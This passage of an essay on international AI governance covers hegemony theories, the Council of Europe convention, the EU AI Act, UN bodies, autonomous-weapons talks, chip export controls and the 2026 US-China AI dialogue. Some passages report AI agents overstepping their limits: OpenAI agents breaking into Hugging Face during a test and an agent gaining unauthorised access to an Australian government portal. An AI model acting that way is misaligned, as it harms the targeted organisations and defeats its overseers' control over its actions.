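Tallberg and colleagues propose a research agenda but do not test it. They describe three ways to explain AI rules, based on the power of major states, common interests, and ideas and norms. They also point out problems that AI poses for existing theories. Most research on how powerful states create institutions comes from periods of Western dominance, so it may need to change for a field in which China is one of the strongest states. AI also has a few rich producers and many scattered users with fewer resources, which affects whose interests governments hear. In 2023 they saw a "regime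 complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge, and expected states to take each issue to whichever institution suited them.

Huw Roberts and three co-authors start from a similar point in "Global AI Governance: Barriers and Pathways Forward" (2024). They identify two obstacles, rivalry between states and the poor functioning of existing international institutions. Because a powerful new organisation would face both, they favour strengthening and coordinating the institutions that already exist. This is close to Keohane's view that it is easier to keep old institutions than to create new ones. Their approach is less useful for limiting the most capable AI systems, because there was no strong institution for that purpose to preserve.

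T. V. Paul, Kai He, Anders Wivel and Markus Kornprobst place AI within a wider account of how international orders change. They expect a period of "contested bipolarity" between the United States and China, lasting no more than about two decades, in which nuclear weapons discourage a major war. They think common risks from AI could lead the two countries to cooperate on its military uses and on protecting state sovereignty. They also raise the possibility, which realists tend to neglect, that AI could strengthen companies and other private groups until states are no longer the main actors. They admit this may overstate what AI will do.

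Other recent research suggests that the two leading powers may dominate less completely than the chip figures imply. *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (Project Syndicate, 2026), by J. P. Singh, describes a computer analysis of AI strategies published by more than 70 countries. The United States and China each had a strategy unlike any other country's, while the other countries formed groups and appeared to learn from one another. Singh infers that something like global cooperation is already happening outside the two leading powers. His findings are better evidence about how ideas spread than about who can enforce them, because similar strategies do not show that countries could make American or Chinese developers follow a rule. The similarities may also simply reflect similar circumstances.

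### Could AI create a new hegemon?

The predictions above take the distribution of power as given, but AI may change it. Laird's *AI and International Security* (2026) discusses a paper by OpenAI researchers who expect AI to affect security mainly by changing the foundations of national power, and less through autonomous weapons or cyber operations.

Government policy can also change the distribution quickly. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Washington has been willing to consider licences for such sales since January. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe a choice between trading technology with China and strictly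 enforcing export controls, but think a middle path is more likely than either. America's lead is therefore partly a result of its own policy, which complicates any theory that treats policy as an effect of power.

Goujon and Reynolds put recursive self-improvement at the centre of the debate over these controls. In this process, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round of work. If it becomes fast enough, a small lead could grow into a very large one. Segal thinks this could leave middle powers permanently behind.

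Measuring a lead in months can hide this effect. If some measure of ability doubles every six and a half months, a country that far behind has half the leader's ability. If the doubling time falls to one month and the follower stays six and a half months behind, the leader has about 90 times the follower's ability. Even that lead might not bring military superiority, since weapons also need factories, soldiers and testing.

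In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding gives reasons to doubt that a lead in invention decides which country becomes dominant. He finds that countries rose when they spread general-purpose technologies (those useful in almost every industry, such as electricity and computers) through their whole economies, which took decades and required large numbers of ordinary engineers. Germany led in advanced chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more from spreading machine tools and standardised manufacturing. If he is right, the country with the best model in 2027 may matter less than the one that makes better use of AI in its hospitals, factories and offices by 2050.

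Diffusion between countries, which is distinct from diffusion within an economy, also limits a leader's advantage. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services are helping Chinese models spread abroad. He and his colleagues think technology spreads too quickly for one power to monopolise a decisive offensive breakthrough in the near term.

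Both kinds of diffusion depend on the leader's technology being available. If a company used its best model only to develop the next one, rivals could not distil its outputs, and the American lead might roughly double, by the Institute for Progress's estimate. Ding's historical cases also involve technologies that could not help spread themselves. An AI system that could replace scarce engineers might remove the obstacle that slowed earlier revolutions. His argument is strong against the assumption that a better model automatically brings national dominance, but weaker against a scenario in which AI speeds up research and its own adoption. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) sensibly argue in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that a government's strategy should allow for several possible paths.

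If the United States pulled far ahead in AI, Kindleberger's theory predicts that it would have more capacity to supply safety rules, and probably more reason to. Gilpin's version suggests that the rules would protect its lead. They might resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but with one permitted power instead of five. Other states might give up the most capable systems in return for access to safe ones, but nobody could force the United States to obey any limits on itself.

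In Ikenberry's bargain, the leading state restrains its own power in return for other states' consent, so it has a reason to accept some binding rules on AI. After the American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026, other states would find that offer harder to believe. The bargain also depends on the leader expecting to need their consent later. In Keohane's repeated game, a leader whose lead looked permanent would have little reason to cooperate, because its partners could no longer punish it.

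For Cox and Arrighi, a monopoly on the best AI would be domination until other countries believed the leader's rules served them too. If China became the leader and much of the world willingly adopted its systems, Arrighi's followers could interpret this as the start of a new cycle. A single company might also develop more advanced AI than any government, including its own. None of the four theories covers that case well, though Cox's comes closest because it addresses the power of firms.

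In Mearsheimer's typology, the winner would probably run an agnostic order. The transition might be more dangerous than the result. If a rival's leaders believed that AI would soon let the other side disarm them, they would have a strong reason to act first by sabotaging its data centres, threatening war or seizing the technology. On Powell's account of relative gains, an agreement would be hardest to reach then. The best opportunity would come earlier, while neither government knew who would win and both could still lose.

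## What have liberal and universal institutions agreed on AI?

Governments have written one binding treaty devoted to AI in general, and it has not taken effect. It is called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. A notice on the website of the Council's secretary general lists eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the text, including the United States, Japan and Mexico but not China.

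### A treaty short of ratifications

A state usually signs a treaty first and accepts its full obligations later, by ratifying it. The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect about three months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three are by Council members. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the European Union had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU is not a Council member, so its ratification does not count towards the three, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately. That leaves the Council's other 19 members, 15 of which have signed.

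If four more signatories, three of them from that group, ratified in December 2026, the convention would take effect in April 2027, after two years and seven months. The Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime had the same threshold and took just as long, so the delay is not yet a sign that governments have lost interest.

They may still have reasons to wait. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, relays the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's argument that the convention is "expressive hard law". A government that signs can present itself as a supporter of AI rules based on human rights, while the text is broad enough to require little change at home. Once the treaty is in force, a conference of its parties will begin to interpret it and monitor how members apply it, and may come to expect more of them. Under the general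 law of treaties, signatories already have a duty not to defeat the convention's object and purpose before they ratify. This applies to the United States, which signed under President Biden.

The parties promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, protect democratic processes, assess and reduce risks, and give people a way to complain. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, these duties would count as legally binding but imprecise, with very little delegation because no court can rule on a breach.

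The exemptions matter more for advanced AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Research on unreleased systems is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. Each party can either apply the convention's obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the obligations, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its own AI Act.

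That choice was a compromise, because the United States and some of its allies had wanted to leave companies out unless a state decided to include them. A follower of Cox would expect this kind of rule, which is universal in form but spares the leading firms. Mearsheimer would expect the defence exemption, but it is weak evidence for his view, since a treaty on human rights might have left out defence anyway.

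### The AI Act and the countries that might copy it

The EU's AI Act is a law for one market, not an agreement between states, but its binding rules on general-purpose models are the most demanding in any of these instruments. Since August 2025, companies that offer such models in the EU have had to document them, summarise the training content and have a copyright policy. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

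The Act's compute threshold is precise but has dated quickly. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable values) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and Meta released one of about that size in 2024. The Act allows for such changes by letting the Commission revise the threshold. A voluntary code of practice fills in vaguer terms such as "systemic risk". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Act itself is binding, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

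The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of European rules abroad the "Brussels effect". A company may apply EU rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more than complying, or a foreign government may copy the rules into its own law.

The first way could work for AI, but only in part. If a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before selling it in Europe, users elsewhere benefit from the same test. But a developer can keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty. The Act also probably doesn't cover a model that a company uses only inside its own American offices.

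Governments have copied European AI rules selectively, and there is better evidence that ideas and vocabulary have spread than that penalties have. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also places safety duties on models above a compute threshold, but its largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Japan's 2025 law has no fines. A Canadian bill with some similar features lapsed in January 2025. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It resembles the European rules, but California's legislators had been working on the subject for some time, and both California and Europe borrowed from what the companies already did.

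Gilpin's version of hegemonic stability theory treats access to a large market as a source of leverage. The AI Act fits that part of the theory, even though the EU is not a hegemon in AI. But a regional regulator can bind foreign firms only while it is willing to face the consequences of a dispute with their government. The Act most affects American companies, and in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against such companies.

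### Recommendations from the rich democracies

The OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, adopted principles on AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Nearly 50 governments, including the United States, now subscribe to them. The principles are general, such as that AI should be transparent, secure and accountable, and they are not legally binding. The G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed a version of them within weeks of their adoption in 2019.

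The most lasting effect of these institutions may be the OECD's definition of an "AI system", which appears almost unchanged in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention. A body with no power to bind anyone thus supplied part of the precision in two binding texts. Keohane's theory predicts something like this, because shared standards make later agreements easier to reach. Cox would reply that rich countries wrote the definition that everyone else received.

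The G7, a group of seven large democracies, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, after talks known as the Hiroshima Process. Under its eleven points, companies should test their systems, let outsiders test them, and share information about incidents. The code is more detailed than the OECD's principles but no more binding. In 2025 the OECD began collecting companies' reports on how they follow the code, but it does not audit these reports, so monitoring depends on the companies' candour.

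### What the United Nations has produced

The UN's nearly universal membership makes its texts broad and weak. Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation who helped negotiate one of these texts, told the podcaster Goldberg that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI remains the most widely accepted set of AI principles. The recommendation is not binding, and the United States has decided to leave UNESCO and other bodies.

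In 2024 UN members agreed on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital cooperation. Dwan recalled that some developing countries resisted its passages on AI safety because they suspected a new Non-Proliferation Treaty that would use "safety" to keep a valuable technology from them. She thinks agreement on managing risks has grown since then. The countries' suspicion has a basis, because the European Parliament has called for an international agreement on such technologies modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, as The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports. Those countries object to the nuclear treaty's unequal rules.

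The compact led the General Assembly to set up two new bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess evidence but may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and others, scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

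Neither body makes rules, so there is little to assess. The panel might be useful if it changes what governments believe. In the repeated game, a fear of disaster helps an agreement to last only if both powers feel it, and a panel that Washington and Beijing both trusted could help to create that shared fear. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, reports that in September the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. The warning did not persuade Washington, one of the two governments that most need to be persuaded. The next day Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

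### The September declaration and the calls that followed

On the day of the panel's warning, 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint declaration. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 signatories. They represent 20 countries, not the 22 that many reports count, because two signatories are Finnish and one is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports, and neither did Italy or Poland.

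The signatories want companies to adopt safety procedures with "mandatory" testing before release and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate standards and report serious incidents to one another. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes certain levels of capability.

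The declaration does not contain the word "binding", although some newspapers described it as a call for binding government oversight. It creates no legal obligation, names no capability level and gives nobody authority, so it scores close to zero on all three of Abbott and colleagues' dimensions. It also does not specify who would make the testing mandatory.

Its sponsors have deliberately left the form open. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report based on Politico's, Stubb would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but does not want anyone to reject the idea merely because it carries the UN's name. Støre hopes that the G7 and the G20 will take it up because they are smaller and more focused. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*,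 Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, objects to the whole approach. He argues that a world treaty would take years, while the EU and the United States could already use existing laws to hold developers liable and threaten their executives with prison. His point about speed is hard to dispute, but his alternative relies on the American government choosing to prosecute and does not address companies in China.

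Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". In a framework convention, states first agree on principles and a procedure and add precise commitments later, as they did for the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan thought it too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money involved. He wanted testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and a real stake for countries without advanced models. President Erdoğan of Türkiye asked for a common legal framework in the same week. Singapore has not offered a draft. The Montreal Protocol was easier to agree on than AI rules are likely to be, because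 few companies made the chemicals that damage the ozone layer and substitutes were on the way.

*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Later that month, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked an AI safety summit in Barbados for a multilateral framework by next year, with independent and credible oversight, according to The Brussels Times. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press for the framework.

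The coalition behind the September declaration resembles the middle powers in which Kahler places some hope. It is relevant to the liberal institutionalist claim that rules can begin without a hegemon, but so far it has only begun to ask for such rules. Several of its members, including Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, are not democracies, which fits Ikenberry's "large and thin" order better than a liberal one.

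### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Dwan traces the UN's work on the subject to 2013, when a human rights investigator, Christof Heyns, raised it in a report. In 2014 the discussion moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers through separate protocols. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that nobody objected would be 28 per cent.

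The parties hold a full review every five years. In 2021 most wanted to start negotiating binding rules, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Few parties supported an American proposal to spend two years considering a code of conduct. The parties settled for ten more days of discussion in 2022.

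The next review opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties negotiate a binding treaty within one year. The United States instead wanted non-binding guidelines and a five-year process. Russia and Israel also signalled they would oppose binding rules, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, which draws on reporting by NPR and the German news agency DPA.

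Russia did most of the blocking. On the first day it refused to accept the agenda unless observers spoke only at the end. No other state supported the demand, but the session had to adjourn. Later in the week Russian delegates asked for changes to passages of the draft report unrelated to autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) relays that diplomats told the Guardian Russia was stalling in bad faith, while the Americans were at least seeking a text everyone could accept.

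Reports conflict on whether France and Germany supported binding rules. NPR counted them among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating such rules, while the Guardian listed them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as countries that resisted a new law. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* suggests a possible explanation for the conflicting accounts of France, which was promoting a mixture of binding and non-binding measures that each side could interpret in its own way.

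The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, but the parties did not commit to making it binding. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass might be half empty. Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by the end of 2026. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, said states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

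The result appears to support Mearsheimer, because military powers kept their freedom of action against the wishes of a large majority. Two details weaken that reading. China was open to a new protocol, although it is one of the powers with most to lose from a real limit. The protocol it supported might constrain it little, however, since Human Rights Watch listed it in 2021 as favouring a ban on use only, which would leave it free to develop the weapons. And because of Russia's obstruction, Washington never had to show whether it would have vetoed a binding mandate alone. The outcome also fits Keohane's theory, because an autonomous drone can look just like a remote-controlled one, so states would struggle to detect a breach.

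Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as others did for landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could have strong terms within a few years, but the countries that build the most advanced ones would probably not join.

### Many partial institutions in place of one host

Tallberg and colleagues called this kind of arrangement a "regime complex". The table grades its main parts.

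| Instrument | United States and China | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | US signed but has not ratified; China outside | Binding once in force | Low | Low: a conference of parties |
| EU AI Act | Neither, but their companies must comply in the EU | Binding on companies | Fairly high | High: the Commission and EU courts |
| OECD principles | US in; China accepts the G20 version | None | Low | Low |
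| G7 code of conduct | US in; China outside | None | Moderate | Low: companies report on themselves |
| UNESCO recommendation | China in; US leaving UNESCO | None | Low | Low |
| UN panel and dialogue | China in; US voted against the panel's members | None | No rules | Advice only |
| September 2026 declaration | Neither | None | Low | None |
| CCW decision of November 2026 | Both | None on weapons | Low | None |

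Keohane and the political scientist David Victor made the best-known case for such arrangements in "The Regime Complex for Climate Change" (2011). They argued that when governments disagree about a problem and do not yet understand it well, a single comprehensive treaty is likely to be weak or to fail. Several looser institutions can adapt faster, each can have the members that suit its subject, and a deadlock in one does not stop the rest. Experience with AI gives this argument some support. The EU regulated models despite the stalemate in Geneva, and other institutions adopted the OECD's definition without a central authority.

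The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in 2009 that overlapping institutions mostly help the strong. A great power has enough lawyers and diplomats to follow every forum and can move an issue to the one it prefers. Overlap also blurs what a state has promised, so a breach does less harm to its reputation, and Keohane's theory relies on reputation. This could happen with incident reporting, which the AI Act, the G7's code, the September declaration and the Paris pledge all provide for, with different recipients and mostly no penalty. A company could report an incident to one body and not the others, and still claim to have met its commitments.

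In "Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared a central AI organisation with a scattered system. They thought a central body could save effort and stop states from picking whichever forum suits them, but might be slow and might have to choose between wide membership and strong rules. A badly designed one could be worse than none. The record so far fits their dilemma, since the EU AI Act's strong rules cover only one market and the UN, which includes nearly every state, has no binding rules on AI.

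These overlapping agreements also leave a gap in military AI. The convention excludes defence, the AI Act excludes systems that serve only military purposes, and the UN's panel and dialogue cover only civilian AI. That leaves military uses mainly to the CCW, where any one government can block an agreement. The CCW's talks concern weapons, not the general-purpose models that armies increasingly use to choose targets.

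## What have the United States and China built, separately and together?

The United States and China have committed to little in the wider institutions that deal with AI. Each has put more effort into its own grouping. The American one depends mainly on chips, and the Chinese one on help with development and on models that anyone can download. The two governments have also been talking to each other about AI since May 2026.

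### American controls on chips and models

Export controls have more legal force than anything else in either grouping. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls also cover many chips that foreign companies make with American technology, so a Taiwanese manufacturer of such chips has to obey them whether or not Taiwan's government agrees. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make essential chipmaking equipment, added their own controls in 2023 after pressure from Washington.

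In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have used the controls to sort countries into three groups. It would have given 18 allies almost free access to the chips, capped what most other countries could import, and kept the chips from China and other adversaries. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and has preferred to negotiate with countries one at a time.

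It has also made exceptions for China. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department considers licences for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case. The rule required testing in the United States and limited shipments to China to half of what American customers bought. In November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to build up its own chip industry. The Straits Times reported his remarks and new restrictions that the Commerce Department had introduced on 16 November, which also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power.

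The United States tries to attract other countries as well as restrict them. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an AI exports programme, in which groups of American companies offer foreign customers a complete package of chips, data centres, models and applications, with government help in financing. In December 2025 the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed the Pax Silica declaration, which commits them politically to securing the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished chips. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. The declaration is not a treaty, so its commitments are not legally binding.

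These packages do not remove the risk that countries relying on American models will lose access to them. In June 2026, foreign users lost access to two Anthropic models. A country that has bought chips can keep running them until they wear out, but access to a model over the internet can end suddenly.

### China's offer

China's official documents promise an inclusive approach to AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' development of AI, and insists on respect for national sovereignty. In July 2025 the government added a non-binding Global AI Governance Action Plan, which covers computing infrastructure, shared standards and training for poorer countries, and treats the United Nations as the main forum.

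Premier Li Qiang presented the plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered there. A year later, on 17 July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at the annual Shanghai conference, according to Asia Times. Judging by the number, China's offer is popular, but a partnership can be anything from a training course to a shared data centre. A government that mainly wants computers and engineers might join but be unwilling to let Beijing write its safety rules.

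China's open models have probably spread its influence further than its diplomacy has. Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the parameters of many of their models under licences that let anyone run and change them. A user who has downloaded one does not need permission to keep using it. This makes the models attractive to a government that worries about losing access, but it also gives China very little leverage, because China could withhold later versions but could not take back existing copies.

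China has more leverage over minerals. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which many electronic components need, and it tightened its export controls on them in 2025. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which reprints a White House account of Xi's September visit, lists rare earth shortages among the problems the two governments were still trying to solve. China's rare earth controls are its closest equivalent to the American controls on chips, though they are not part of its AI grouping.

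### How far do these resemble Mearsheimer's bounded orders?

Mearsheimer predicted that the United States and China would each lead a thick bounded order, one that excludes the rival and strongly affects what its members do. Some of the instruments fit this description much better than others.

| Instrument | Who is bound | Who is left out | Can participants refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | Sellers of chips that use American technology, in any country | China, apart from licensed sales | Hardly, if they need the technology; China can decline to buy |
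| US AI exports programme | Only those who sign a contract | Countries under strict export controls | Yes |
| Pax Silica | Nobody in law | China | Yes, though Washington might retaliate |
| China's action plan and proposed organisation | Nobody under the plan | Nobody in principle | Yes |
| Chinese open models | Users, by a permissive licence | Almost nobody | Yes, and they can keep a model they have downloaded |

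The American grouping fits fairly well. It leaves out China on purpose, and several of its members already rely on American military protection. But most of its strength comes from American export law, which controls hardware, and little comes from rules that the members made together. They have not agreed on common tests for dangerous models or on limits to training.

The Chinese grouping does not fit the realist account well. It is formally open to all and its members have almost no obligations, so it resembles a large, thin order sponsored by China. Realists could reply that China is still recruiting members and may ask more of them later. That is possible, but China would first need something valuable that it could withhold from them.

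Membership also overlaps. India and the United Arab Emirates have signed Pax Silica, and both belong to BRICS, whose leaders called in July 2025 for AI governance centred on the United Nations. Singapore signed Pax Silica in December 2025, a month after its national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen as the basis for a model of South-East Asian languages. These countries see little reason to choose between the United States and China as long as American companies sell the better chips and Chinese companies release good models for free.

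Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said on 1 December that the United States was not making countries in the region face an "existential choice" between it and China, though it did "insist on a favorable balance of power", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But if the controls on rented chips become stricter, a country that hosts data centres for customers from both sides may have to choose anyway.

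### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

The current talks grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The Biden administration had held one such meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi*, the American China specialist Robert Daly called this the first nuclear agreement of any kind between the two countries.

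Each side has credited the talks to its own strength. Bessent said in May that he doubted there would be discussions on AI if China were ahead. He added that Washington would put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In Gilpin's terms, this is a hegemon's plan. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators thought the Americans wanted to talk because they feared China was pulling ahead. It is just as likely that each government wanted to talk because it was worried about the other's models.

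Trade negotiators took charge of the AI dialogue, rather than diplomats or the armed forces. From 20 to 23 September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York and Washington, set up the dialogue within their existing trade talks, and held its first session, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Keohane thought that grouping issues like this made bargains easier, but it also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes unrelated to AI, such as a failure of the trade truce. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that the two governments had extended the truce by only two months beyond 10 November.

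Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. At the White House, Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control" (both quoted in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The summit confirmed the dialogue and a separate channel for incidents, but produced no limit on AI.

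ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the US and Chinese official texts, which are nearly identical. Both describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel". The clearest difference is the name. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to the term, while the Chinese State Council called them an "AI Dialogue". Asked about this, China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", but did not adopt the term.

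The dispute over the name could matter if the two sides ever drafted a rule. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, whereas many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Depending on the definition, a ban on "superintelligence" would cover all AI or only those systems.

The governments also disagree about what the talks are for. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called them an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wanted the UN to have a central role. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) adds that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

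### What would the incident channel do?

If an AI agent from the United States or China broke into the other country's electricity grid, the government under attack would have to decide quickly whether somebody had ordered it. A warning from the other government could help. A similar incident has already happened between friendly countries, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June.

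As a hypothetical example, suppose the victim initially sees a 40 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate. It believes that the other government would send a warning after 90 per cent of accidents, and also after 20 per cent of deliberate attacks, to disguise them as accidents. The victim's estimate then falls to 13 per cent if a warning arrives and rises to 84 per cent if none does.

The second result is a reason for caution, because silence looks suspicious once a channel exists. If the other government defined "incident" more narrowly and said nothing about a real accident, the channel would have made matters worse. The two sides therefore need to agree on when to call.

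The United States and China have not published any such agreement. The White House did not say what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other. By mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

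Bessent gave the fullest account of American aims in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared dangers and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. Yeni Şafak had earlier reported his suggestion that later talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

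Two days after the speech, a China Daily editorial accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting China's access to technology. American officials see no contradiction, because they regard their lead in AI as part of their defence. But the rivalry does make it harder to share test methods, because a test that reveals a model's dangerous abilities may also reveal how capable it is, which each side is trying to keep from the other.

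### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced an understanding on military AI the next day, but it appeared in no written statement. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also held a three-way meeting and did issue a joint statement on other sensitive matters. The Korea Times lists its subjects as UN reform, nuclear risk reduction, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts, but not AI. Perhaps the two presidents had not settled the details of the understanding, or perhaps Bessent described a loose exchange as something firmer, but no public evidence shows which.

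Even a written version would need much more detail. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, published by Centrum.cz, asks whether one person's approval of a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm every strike. If one approval were enough, an officer could approve an attack in the morning and let drones choose hundreds of targets by the evening. Requiring confirmation of every strike would change how both armies fight. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI precisely to make decisions faster than its opponents. He also warned that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations and decide very little themselves.

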